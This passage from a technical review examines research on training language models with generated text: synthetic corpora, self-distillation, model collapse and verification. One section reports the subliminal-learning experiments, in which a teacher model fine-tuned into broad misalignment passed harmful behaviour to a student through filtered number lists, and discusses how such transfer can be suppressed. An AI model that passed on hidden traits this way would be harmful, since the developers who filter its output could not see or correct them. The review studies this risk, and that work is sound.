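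To compare SYNTH with human text, the researchers trained three models of about 600 million parameters that differed only in their pretraining data. Neither of the models trained on human text could give valid multiple-choice answers, so the researchers fine-tuned them on about 100 million tokens of conversations and test questions:

| Pretraining data | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests | GPU-hours, including generation |
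|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% | 2,379 |
| English Wikipedia | 26.1% | 10.2% | About 945 |
| Educational PDFs | 25.1% | 13.5% | About 1,019 |

The comparison doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that SYNTH's advantage can't be only a matter of format. The SYNTH model saw questions and answers throughout its 158 billion tokens of training, while the other two saw them only in a final stage that used about 0.2% of their compute. Both still scored close to chance on the multiple-choice tests, so those scores are a poor measure of how much they had learned. SYNTH also took more than twice as much compute when its share of the data generation is included, and that figure divides the generation compute among four models and leaves out the calls to Gemini.

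Niklaus and colleagues got a very different result with the earlier release of SYNTH. A model trained on it scored 10.03 on their benchmarks, compared with 8.83 for low-rated web pages, 11.82 for high-rated FineWeb pages and 13.77 for DCLM. They gave the model three worked examples and compared the probabilities of possible answers, a method that suits models trained on ordinary documents. Pleias and its colleagues used SYNTH's chat format and let the model reason before answering. Each test therefore favours one kind of training data, and neither result settles which corpus is better for training.

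The 600-million-parameter SYNTH model did well for its amount of training compared with models from other developers. It came within 5 points of Qwen3-0.6B on the multiple-choice tests and within 1 point on the open-ended ones, although Qwen3-0.6B had trained on about 36 trillion tokens. But this comparison leaves out the very large corpora that Gemini and Gemma had learned from before they helped to write SYNTH.

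Removing the reasoning text from SYNTH while keeping the questions and answers lowered the average on the open-ended tests from 24.3% to 22.0% and hardly changed the multiple-choice average. Each result comes from a single run.

### Facts outside the source articles

Another test examined factual knowledge. The researchers asked their largest model, which has 13 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token, what it knew about various subjects. They then checked its statements against Wikipedia and did the same for OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses a similar number of parameters per token:

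| Model | Subjects | Declined to answer | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | Among the source articles | 20% | 82% |
| SYNTH | Not among them | 67% | 62% |
| OLMoE | Among the source articles | 1% | 83% |
| OLMoE | Not among them | 7% | 81% |

Accuracy here is the share of checkable statements that Wikipedia supported. The SYNTH model matched OLMoE on the subjects in its source articles after training on about a hundredth as many tokens, which suggests that rewording teaches selected facts efficiently. It had learned much less about other subjects, but its frequent refusals were appropriate and probably came from training examples in which the right response was to admit uncertainty.

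The result illustrates in practice the limit on contingent information. The process could turn one passage into a hundred questions and answers, but it added few facts about subjects that the source articles didn't cover. Although the generators had learned many more facts, the pipeline kept their answers close to the passages. The researchers accept that the choice of articles sets a hard limit on what their models can learn. In the release post, Pleias also conceded that fully synthetic training was unlikely to produce a model like GPT-5 yet.

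### Format, selection and inherited knowledge

When model-written text trains a better model than web text does, the reason could be its format, the content the generator kept, or the knowledge the generator added. Most of these experiments change all three at once.

The encyclopedic version of the bicycle page changes the format by using complete sentences, but it also leaves out the navigation menu, which a good filter could have removed without rewriting. Kang and colleagues compared rephrased text with unfiltered web pages, so their speed-up may come partly from cleaning. In *BeyondWeb*, an 8-billion-parameter model beat one trained on ordinary web pages by 7.1 points, but its synthetic text came from carefully selected pages, so the gain may also partly reflect that selection. Niklaus and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by starting from highly rated pages, although their generators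 could still select the most useful parts of each page.

An experiment could measure the effect of selection by having the generator mark which sentences to keep, then training a second model on those sentences in their original wording. If the second model did as well as one trained on rephrased text, the new wording would have added nothing.

Inherited knowledge is harder to rule out, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the gains from rephrasing. Larger generators contain more knowledge but don't produce consistently better data, and SmolLM2's text was the most useful despite its many wrong equations. DatologyAI also found that simple summaries of web pages nearly matched Cosmopedia, which was generated from a model's own knowledge at a much higher cost. The company concludes that synthetic data does more than transfer knowledge from a strong model to a weaker one. DatologyAI sells data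 curation and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the other studies' results on generator size also support it.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also tested whether rephrasing helps only because the generator is stronger than the learner. It made the learner five times larger and kept the generator fixed. The benefit of rephrasing grew, when it should have shrunk if the generator's strength were the only cause. Kang and colleagues had predicted that the benefit would shrink as learners grew for models trained only on rephrased text, but their prediction relied on extrapolation and assumed plenty of fresh web text.

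Even the smallest useful generators had been pretrained, so none of this evidence shows that a generator would work without knowledge from human text. A stricter test would use a generator trained only on the learner's own corpus, with no outside teacher.

Most of the generators had also been through instruction tuning, which is training on example requests and good responses after pretraining. These included Mistral-7B-Instruct, SmolLM2 and the Gemma models that Niklaus and colleagues used. The small models that generated SYNTH learned from Gemini's responses, which had a similar effect. A model trained on the generators' output can therefore pick up ways of explaining and answering that come from instruction tuning and are rare in web text. A generator with only pretraining would remove that influence, but it might not follow requests for a table or a list of questions reliably enough to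 produce the data.

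## Experiments in which a model extends its own corpus

Researchers can rule out knowledge inherited from a stronger model by training the generator only on the learner's own corpus. That corpus is then the only source of facts, and the generator adds only computation and random choices. If the learner still improves, ordinary training must have failed to use some of the information in the corpus.

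A closed design of this kind still depends on human text, but it can show that a model can acquire an ability with less of it than ordinary training uses. Most published designs aren't completely closed, so the outside help in each one matters.

### Learning from pairs of documents

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, but many documents are related, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (SBP) tries to use these relationships in three steps:

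1. **Pair similar documents.** An embedding model converts each document into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar lists for similar documents. The researchers find each document's 200 nearest neighbours and keep the pairs above a similarity threshold. They drop any pair that shares a run of 13 tokens, which removes near-copies.
2. **Train a synthesizer.** They take a model that has already trained on the corpus and train it further to predict the second document of each pair from the first. A document can have many partners, so the model learns to write varied continuations of the same topic.
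3. **Extend the corpus.** They pick documents at random and have the synthesizer write a new one from each. A new model then trains from scratch on the original and generated documents together.

The synthesizer gets no instructions about what to write. Given a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego, it produced an essay about espresso machines in one sample and a promotional article in another. The post complained that one café didn't know how to make excellent espresso, but the article called the same café's baristas amazing. The synthesizer had learned how people write about coffee but had no way to check which cafés were good.

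Factual errors are fairly common in synthesized documents. An automated check found them in 15.1% of documents from a synthesizer trained on 10 billion tokens, 8.7% of documents from one trained on 50 billion, and 1.8% of real documents.

In the smaller experiment, the models had 3 billion parameters and a budget of 200 billion tokens, with 10 billion tokens of human text. The baseline only repeated that text, and the oracle trained only on new text. The SBP model saw 75 billion synthetic tokens once and the human text 12.5 times. The larger experiment used 50 billion tokens of human text and a budget of 1 trillion. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, adds a model with 6 billion parameters. These are the average scores on six question-answering tests:

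| Model and training budget | Baseline | Gain from SBP | Oracle's gain | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 47.7% | 2.3 points | 5.5 points | 42% |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 55.4% | 0.8 points | 1.7 points | 48% |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 58.3% | 1.3 points | 2.3 points | 58% |

(At the larger scale the researchers ran out of unique text, so the oracle saw 482 billion tokens about twice.)

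The results in the last two rows are less certain than they look. To justify that oracle, the researchers compared a model trained on 400 billion different tokens with one that saw 200 billion tokens twice. Their average scores differed by only 0.1 points, but their scores on individual tests differed by up to 5 points in either direction. If those differences are mostly chance, an average over six tests could easily shift by a point, which is more than the 3-billion-parameter model gained from SBP at this scale.

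The perplexity results are similar. At the smaller scale, SBP lowered perplexity on web text from 5.74 to 5.21, about half of the oracle's improvement. At 1 trillion tokens, SBP achieved only about a sixth of the oracle's improvement with 3 billion parameters and less than a third with 6 billion. The small-scale result is good evidence that a model can get more from its corpus than repetition provides, but the evidence that this continues at larger scale is weaker.

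The design also relies on an outside embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, to choose the pairs. That model only had to identify related documents, so it probably contributed little knowledge.

### What the comparison leaves out

SBP uses more than twice the baseline's compute in total, although its researchers call the comparison compute-matched because all the final models train on the same number of tokens. The synthesizer starts from a finished baseline model, so the method needs a complete baseline run before the final run can begin. It also uses compute to search for pairs, train the synthesizer further and generate the new text.

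A simpler way to use twice the compute is to train a model twice as large on the same repeated text. The researchers tried this at the smaller scale, and the 6-billion-parameter model gained 2.7 points on the question-answering tests, slightly more than the 2.3 from SBP. It improved less than SBP did on web-text perplexity and more on the last-word test LAMBADA.

SBP still has a practical advantage, since it produces a smaller model that takes less compute to run. But the comparison suggests that generating text is only one of several ways to extract more from the corpus.

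### Whether the Bayesian account explains the gain

The researchers explain SBP with a model of how people write. A writer first picks a concept c, then writes a document d about it. Two documents about the same concept are related only through c, so the probability of the second given the first is

P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ P(d₂ | c) · P(c | d₁)

where the sum runs over all concepts. To predict the second document well, the synthesizer has to infer the concept behind the first. The researchers argue that ordinary pretraining misses this signal, and that the generated documents pass it on to the new model.

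The first half of the argument is a reasonable description of what the synthesizer learns. The second half has a gap. Suppose the synthesizer were perfect and its starting documents were a fair sample of everything people write. Averaging over the starting documents gives

Σ P(d₁) · P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ P(c) · P(d₂ | c) = P(d₂)

An ideal synthesizer would produce documents with the same distribution as ordinary human ones. If 30% of human documents are about cooking, 30% of the synthetic ones would be too, and they would read just like the originals. The extra text would be valuable when text is scarce, but a perfect model of single documents could supply it without any pairs of documents.

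The benefit must therefore depend on how real models differ from this ideal. Conditioning on a seed may keep a weak generator on topic or make its output more varied. The researchers partly accept this, since they attribute the improvement to the transformer's poor inductive bias, meaning that the transformer doesn't connect related documents by itself.

### More passes, stronger regularization and ensembles

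In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens of web text if compute were unlimited. With the usual settings, repeating the text too often or making the model too large raised the validation loss. The models were overfitting, or learning accidental patterns in the training text that don't hold elsewhere.

One remedy is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so a weight stays large only if training on the data keeps increasing it. Developers commonly use a value of 0.1, but the best value for the largest models in this study was about 30 times higher. Another is an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models trained from different random starting weights.

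The table shows validation losses in nats. The values for unlimited models are extrapolations:

| Training method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best result | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, 300 million parameters | 3.57 |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models | 3.32 |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models | 3.17 |

Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the last figure. That estimate depends on several layers of fitted curves. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the usual recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

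The approach also worked for continued training of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens with the original settings averaged 39.2%.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, so Kim and colleagues used generated text to compress the eight-model ensemble into a single 300-million-parameter model. The ensemble generated text with no prompt, and the single model trained on a mixture of this text and the original corpus. That model reached a loss of 3.36 and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of that size.

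They then replaced the ensemble with a single 300-million-parameter model. A new model of the same size and architecture, trained on the mixture of real and generated text, reached a loss of about 3.43. Its perplexity was 13% lower than that of the best model of that size trained without generated text. No outside model wrote, selected or graded any of the text, so this is the cleanest closed experiment of the group.

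The improvement seems paradoxical because the second model outperforms the source of its extra data. Kim and colleagues point to theoretical work by Allen-Zhu and Li on data in which several features can each predict the right answer. A single network tends to learn only some of those features. The second model learns some from the original corpus by itself and picks up others from the output of the first model, which learned them from the same corpus, so it behaves a little like an ensemble of two.

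The teacher wrote its text without any seed documents, so a model can benefit from generated text even when no one has paired related documents. Some of SBP's gain may therefore come simply from training on generated text, though pairing might add to the benefit. The SBP experiments also used the same training settings in every run, and the repetition baseline might have done better with stronger weight decay.

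### Steering the generator towards what the learner lacks

SBP generates its extra text once. In Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, the generator changes as the learner improves. Their system, SynPro, starts with the human corpus and a first set of rewritten documents, then repeats three stages:

1. The learner trains on all the available text until its loss on a separate reference set stops improving.
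2. Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator to produce text that earns higher rewards, given what the learner knows at this point.
3. The adjusted generator rewrites the whole corpus again, and the new text joins the training data.

The generator either rephrases a document or reformats it, for example as a question with an answer. Its reward has three parts. A small language model scores the quality of the writing. A faithfulness reward penalises output that departs from the source document. The third part, influence, estimates how much a passage x would help the learner:

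influence = L(x, learner now) − L(x, learner after training on the reference set)

Suppose the learner's loss on a passage is 3.0, and training briefly on the reference set lowers it to 2.8. The passage's influence is then 0.2. This number is used to estimate how much training on the passage would lower the loss on the reference set. For small updates, both effects depend on how closely the two gradients align, so one approximates the other. Measuring the loss on the passages takes much less compute, because a single update on the reference set is enough to score every passage.

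The reward resembles the one in Cowsik and colleagues' self-play, except that the favoured direction comes from the reference set instead of the learner's own recent training. The reference set is FLAN, a collection of language tasks written as instructions.

Yu and Xiong gave each learner a tenth of the text that would normally suit its size. They compared SynPro with repetition, and with a model that trained on new human text throughout. The scores are averages over nine tests:

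| Learner | Human text | Repetition | SynPro | New human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion tokens | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |

They also express the gain in effective tokens, the amount of new human text that would give the same score in a single pass. By this measure, SynPro was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as repetition. The upper figure isn't comparable to the 5.17 of Kim and colleagues, who asked how much more text the repetition recipe itself would need and measured loss instead of test scores.

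In the two larger settings, SynPro beat a model trained on far more human text. Extra facts in SynPro's corpus can't explain this, but the individual scores suggest that the format of its text contributed. With 1.1 billion parameters, SynPro scored 5 points higher on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, than the model trained on new human text, but 3 points lower on HellaSwag. Niklaus and colleagues found a similar trade-off.

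Format explains only part of SynPro's lead over repetition. When Yu and Xiong fine-tuned the 1.1-billion-parameter models on FLAN, which gave all of them practice with such tasks, the lead shrank only from 4.1 to 3.7 points. SynPro also made the model better at predicting ordinary text, lowering the loss on held-out web text from 2.855 to 2.771, a drop of about 8% in perplexity.

### How much of SynPro's gain came from outside

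SynPro's generator started as OLMo2-1B-Instruct, a model that other developers had already pretrained and tuned to follow instructions. Reward training raised the share of its reformatted passages that an automated judge rated faithful to their sources from 35% to 96%. In the 400-million-parameter setting, SynPro closed 79% of the gap between repetition and new human text, but only 39% when the faithfulness reward was removed. If the benefit had come mainly from OLMo's own knowledge, restricting the generator to the source should have reduced it.

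A more direct test replaced OLMo with a 400-million-parameter model trained repeatedly on the same small corpus. After instruction tuning on FLAN and the same reward training, its text closed 68% of the gap, so most of the gain doesn't require a stronger writer. The process still relied on outside sources, because other models graded quality and faithfulness, and FLAN supplied both the instruction tuning and the reference set. These sources provided some of the guidance about which questions to ask, although the facts came from the corpus.

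SynPro also hasn't been compared with the strongest version of repetition. Its baselines include repeating only the best documents, but not heavier weight decay or ensembles. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the whole SynPro process took 614 GPU-hours. The repetition baseline took roughly 340, based on the reported compute per token, so the same compute could have trained nearly two such models, almost enough for a small ensemble. The models and corpora are close in size to those of Kim and colleagues, so a direct comparison would take little compute.

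### A small corpus with an outside writer

Synthetic continued pretraining has the narrower aim of teaching an existing model the contents of a small collection. The main experiment used 265 articles and short books with fewer than 2 million tokens in total. Its generation method, EntiGraph, lists the people, places and ideas in each text, then prompts a model to write about how they are related. A book with 50 such items has 1,225 possible pairs, so even a short text can produce a lot of varied material.

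The synthetic corpus grew to 455 million tokens. After training on it, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered questions about the books without access to their text. Its accuracy rose from about 39% to 56%, increasing as the corpus grew. Continued training on the original books did not improve accuracy, and training on simple paraphrases raised it only slowly. This extends the result from invented biographies to real books.

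However, GPT-4 did the writing, and Yang describes this as permitted distillation, which SBP was designed to avoid. After an experiment with a weaker generator, Yang concludes that EntiGraph mainly teaches the contents of the books rather than just transferring GPT-4's knowledge. That is plausible, since the questions are about details of particular texts, and the books supplied those details. But GPT-4 also read each text and worked out connections between distant passages, so much of the comprehension came from an outside model.

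### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Checking generated text for false statements and departures from the source may not catch everything it passes on to a model trained on it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Asked for its favourite animal, the new model chose the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

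Students picked up harmful traits as well as harmless preferences. In another experiment, the teacher had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. A student trained on number lists it generated sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Teachers also passed on traits through computer code and written reasoning.

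Transfer depends mainly on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. It generally failed between different base models. It also failed when the researchers put the number lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them, which suggests that the lists don't contain a message that any capable model could decode.

A simple calculation shows why the starting point matters. Near a given set of weights, a model's output changes by roughly J·δ when its weights change by δ, where J records how sensitive the output is to each weight. Suppose fine-tuning changed the teacher's weights by δ. A student that starts from the same weights and takes a small step to imitate the teacher's output moves in the direction Jᵀ(Jδ). The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

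δ · Jᵀ(Jδ) = |Jδ|² ≥ 0

With two weights, let J = (1, 2) and let the teacher's change be (0.3, 0). The output shifts by 0.3, and the student moves in the direction (0.3, 0.6). Its first weight moves the same way as the teacher's, even though the output might have nothing to do with the trait. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so any overlap would be due to chance. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general result, but it covers only a small step and doesn't guarantee that a trait will transfer in a long training run.

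In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) later traced the effect in language models mostly to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Excluding those tokens from training largely stopped the preferences from transferring. Rewording the prompts that produced the data was also usually enough to suppress the effect.

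Subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a starting point, so it is unlikely to explain the self-distillation gains of Kim and colleagues, whose student started from new random weights. It is a more realistic concern when developers fine-tune a model on text from another version of itself, because the two versions do share a starting point.

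## Studies of training on generated text over many generations

The self-distillation experiment by Kim and colleagues ended after one round. Over many rounds, small errors can build up from one model to the next and cause model collapse. The risk depends largely on whether the original data stays in the training set and whether the generated data is checked.

### A normal distribution fitted to its own samples

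Model collapse can occur without a language model. For example, we can draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. We then draw 100 numbers from the fitted distribution, fit again, and repeat.

The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance between the numbers and their own mean. Because that mean comes from the same numbers, it fits them slightly too well, and the estimate is too small by an average factor of 1 − 1/100:

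expected variance after n rounds = 0.99ⁿ

After 100 rounds, the expected variance is about 0.37. A few runs with large variances pull up this average, so most runs end below it. In the median run, only about 13% of the variance is left.

Correcting the bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100 keeps the expected variance at 1, but the median still falls to about 0.36 after 100 rounds. This happens because random errors multiply from round to round. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original value. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that with unbiased estimates and a fixed sample size, the variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability 1.

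The tails of the distribution disappear first. At the start, about 1 number in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. Once the variance has fallen to 0.37, that same distance is about five standard deviations (ignoring any shift in the mean), and fewer than one number in a million lies beyond it. Values near the mean become more common.

Rare facts are in the tail of the distribution of text. Suppose one document in a million mentions the year a certain village was founded, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a million documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the year, in which case the next model has nothing to learn it from. The year can't be deduced from other facts, so further computation on the new corpus can't recover it. Copying and nesting occur in a large share of documents, so they should last for many more generations.

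### Collapse in a language model

Shumailov and colleagues also produced the first prominent result for language models. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a pretrained model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on other articles from 115 to 34. The model then generated the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block of the training articles, producing a synthetic dataset the same size as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and continued the process for nine generations.

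When the researchers kept none of the original text, perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation and trained for twice as many epochs, performance fell only slightly. Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some to which it would have assigned a very low one. The ninth-generation model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

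Repetition wasn't the only cause. Penalising repeated phrases made the results worse and doubled perplexity compared with the original.

The models generated their text with beam search, which probably made the damage worse. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling from the model's whole distribution, so even a perfect model would lose unusual text. The experiment also discarded most or all of the original data in each generation, which a developer has no reason to do.

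### Replacing data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when new synthetic data is added to the old data instead of replacing it. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, and each model generated a new dataset of the same size for the next one. The loss on the original kind of story rose steadily when new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

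The accumulating models also had more data to train on, so the researchers ran a control in which the synthetic dataset grew just as fast but the earlier data was thrown away. The loss still rose, though more slowly. (TinyStories is itself model-written, so even the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic.)

Their proof for linear regression shows why keeping the old data helps. Suppose each model only has to estimate a number w from batches of noisy measurements. The first batch is real, and each later batch consists of the previous model's estimate plus new noise. Let eₙ be the error that the noise in batch n would cause in an estimate from that batch alone. With replacement, the new estimate is

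wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ

so the errors pile up at full size. With accumulation, the estimate is the average of all n batches. The first n − 1 batches already average to wₙ₋₁, so

wₙ = [(n − 1)wₙ₋₁ + (wₙ₋₁ + eₙ)] / n = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

The total error is e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. If each has an expected square of s², the expected squared error is

s² (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < s² · π²/6 ≈ 1.645 s²

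In the full regression model, s² = σ²d/(T − d − 1), where T is the number of examples per batch, d the number of inputs and σ² the variance of the noise. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) had already derived the steady growth under replacement. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of its value in the first round:

| Round | Replace the data | Replace it with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
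|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

In this model, accumulating data keeps the error bounded, but the synthetic data does not improve the estimate. Adding 99 synthetic batches to one real batch raises the squared error by 63%, whereas a hundred real batches would cut it to about a hundredth of its original value.

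*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends the positive result to maximum-likelihood estimation in general. Under standard assumptions, accumulating data avoids collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, if each round has enough samples. The paper also constructs artificial cases that break those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly despite accumulation.

### When a small synthetic share limits progress

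Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about mixtures. They studied a single round of linear regression in which a fixed share p of the examples is synthetic. With n examples and d inputs, where n is much larger than d, the test error is roughly

σ²d/n + p²c²

where c² measures how far the synthetic answers are from the true relationship. The first term shrinks as data grows, but the second doesn't. With plenty of data, the regression settles on a weighted average of the true relationship and the wrong one, so its error is p times the gap between them, and squaring that gives p²c².

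This is the source of the warning that 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. With 100 inputs and both σ² and c² equal to 1, a 1% synthetic share sets an error floor of 0.0001. The ordinary error takes a million examples, or 10,000 per input, to fall to that level. With a 10% share, the floor is 0.01, and the ordinary error reaches it at 10,000 examples.

The result depends on the synthetic share staying fixed, the synthetic answers remaining wrong by the same amount however much data there is, and nobody filtering them. It also depends on the model fitting one linear rule to both sources, whereas a language model can often use context to distinguish kinds of document and predict each kind differently.

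Dohmatob and colleagues also define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from the test data's. Their theorem would therefore also apply to human-written court opinions used to train a model that is tested on novels. This makes it less surprising that Kang and colleagues could lower the loss by mixing rephrased text into web pages.

In experiments with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and generated children's stories, loss fell more slowly when the training data contained a moderate share of synthetic stories. The researchers expect the loss to level off eventually.

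The results for accumulation and for mixtures are compatible because the two groups define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for error that keeps growing, while Dohmatob and colleagues also use it for error that stops falling. Both matter to a developer who buys more data to improve a model.

### Larger models and a fault in the sampler

Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, ran self-training loops on eight models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a filter kept 2,100 of the results, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. Variety often disappeared within three generations, but the main cause was the software that generated the random numbers.

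To choose a token, the software divides each token's probability by a random number and picks the token with the highest result. Suppose "the" has a probability of 0.5 and "castle" 0.1, and their random numbers are 1 and 0.1. The results are 0.5 and 1, so the software picks "castle". If a user sets one random seed for a whole batch, every text in the batch gets the same random numbers, and the software picks "castle" at that position in many unrelated texts. Training on those texts makes "castle" more probable. If the next generation uses the same seed, "castle" gets the same low random number, and the software picks it even more often.

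The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were unique after three generations, for two models that started at 0.98 or higher:

| Random numbers | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all texts, same every generation | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Shared by all texts, new every generation | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| Different for each text, same every generation | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Different for each text, new every generation | 0.999 | 1.000 |

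Liu and Han found signs of the same fault in the released data of a peer-reviewed study of model collapse that used a 27-billion-parameter model. The fault probably doesn't explain the results of Shumailov and colleagues, who used beam search, which normally involves no random draws.

With the fault fixed and the random numbers independent, five of the eight models drifted slowly, as theory predicts, but the other three became incoherent within three generations. The incoherent text still scored well for variety because nonsense rarely repeats itself. In these loops, new text replaced all the earlier training text, so they don't test what happens when text accumulates across generations.

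Accumulating data can also harm a model's skills unevenly. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated synthetic data and examined each of its school mathematics skills separately. The skills that were already strong improved, while the weak ones deteriorated. An average score could hide this pattern, which resembles the early loss of the tails in the normal distribution.

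### Model output on the web

Developers who collect web pages now also collect model output. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that developers often use for training data, and corrected for the detectors' errors. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited, and the share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since the start of 2025. The share was 27.5% on the least-connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones.

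These figures don't show whether the text harms a model trained on it. A page counts even if a person wrote it and used AI only for editing, and people usually choose what to publish. Old pages also remain available, so the web is closer to experiments that add generated text to the original data than to those that replace the data. A direct test would train identical models on equal amounts of text from a 2021 crawl, a 2026 crawl and the same 2026 crawl without the detected pages. The two 2026 models would give the cleaner comparison, because the world also changed between the two crawls.

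### Checking generated data

The loops above mostly pass on whatever a model writes. The outcome can be very different if something outside the model rejects bad output. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference with a transformer trained on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a standard problem in linear algebra. The transformer came within 1% of the correct answer for 20.2% of new matrices. When it generated 50 likely answers for each matrix, at least one was that close 60.4% of the time. The answer it ranked highest was that close only 19.2% of the time, so it often produced a good answer without ranking it first.

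The researchers then trained new models on the first model's answers. A model trained on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the original amount of data, was worse than the first model. When a checker kept only answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled.

They also tested checkers that let some wrong answers through. Suppose a share p of the answers is wrong, and the checker keeps a share φ of the right ones and ψ of the wrong ones. For yes-or-no questions and unlimited data, they prove that a new model learns the right rule if more right answers than wrong ones survive:

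(1 − p)φ > pψ, or p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

The eigenvalue generator was wrong about 80% of the time. By this rule, a checker that keeps every right answer could pass at most a quarter of the wrong ones, leaving 200 right and 200 wrong answers from every 1,000. In practice, new models started to beat the generator when the checker still passed about 54% of the wrong answers and only about a third of the surviving answers were right. One likely reason is that a numerical answer can be wrong in many ways, so the mistakes partly cancel out instead of pushing the model toward a single wrong rule.

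In a second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote summaries of news articles, and the checker compared them with summaries by professionals. A model trained on the best eighth of the generated summaries beat one trained on all the human summaries. However, the checker needed those human summaries to choose, so the method didn't reduce the amount of human writing required. When Llama 3 chose the summaries instead, without the human ones for comparison, its selections were hardly better than random, although it was a better summariser than Llama 2.

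A checker's mistakes also matter more over many rounds. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved for linear regression that repeated training on checked data pulls the model towards the checker's estimate of the truth. If the checker is slightly biased, the model can improve at first because selection removes noise, then level off or get worse as it absorbs the bias. They also trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits and had a second network select its most realistic outputs for 40 rounds. On a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, the generator scored 21.2, compared with 17.6 for one trained on 60,000 real digits. The best checker had been trained on those 60,000 digits, so real data was indirectly responsible for much of the improvement.

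None of this breaks the data processing inequality. If V stands for the checker's verdicts, the synthetic corpus Y now depends on V as well as the original data X, and the limit on what it can reveal about some facts W becomes

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X,V;W)

Checkers differ in what their verdicts add. Human summaries and measured results can supply facts about the world that can't be worked out by reasoning alone. A proof checker contains no facts about the world beyond its rules, but it carries out a computation that the generator can't do reliably by itself. The rules of chess did the same for AlphaZero.

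### Models that set their own problems

A model can also write the problems, as long as a program can check the answers. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, built such a system for Rust, a programming language. Their verifier proves that a program meets a formal specification for every permitted input, whereas a unit test covers only the cases its author thought of. The system repeats three steps:

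1. The solver attempts each specification several times, and the verifier checks every attempt.
2. A fresh copy of the original model trains on the verified solutions, with at most one per problem.
3. A proposer receives examples labelled by how often the solver succeeded, and writes new specifications at a requested level of difficulty.

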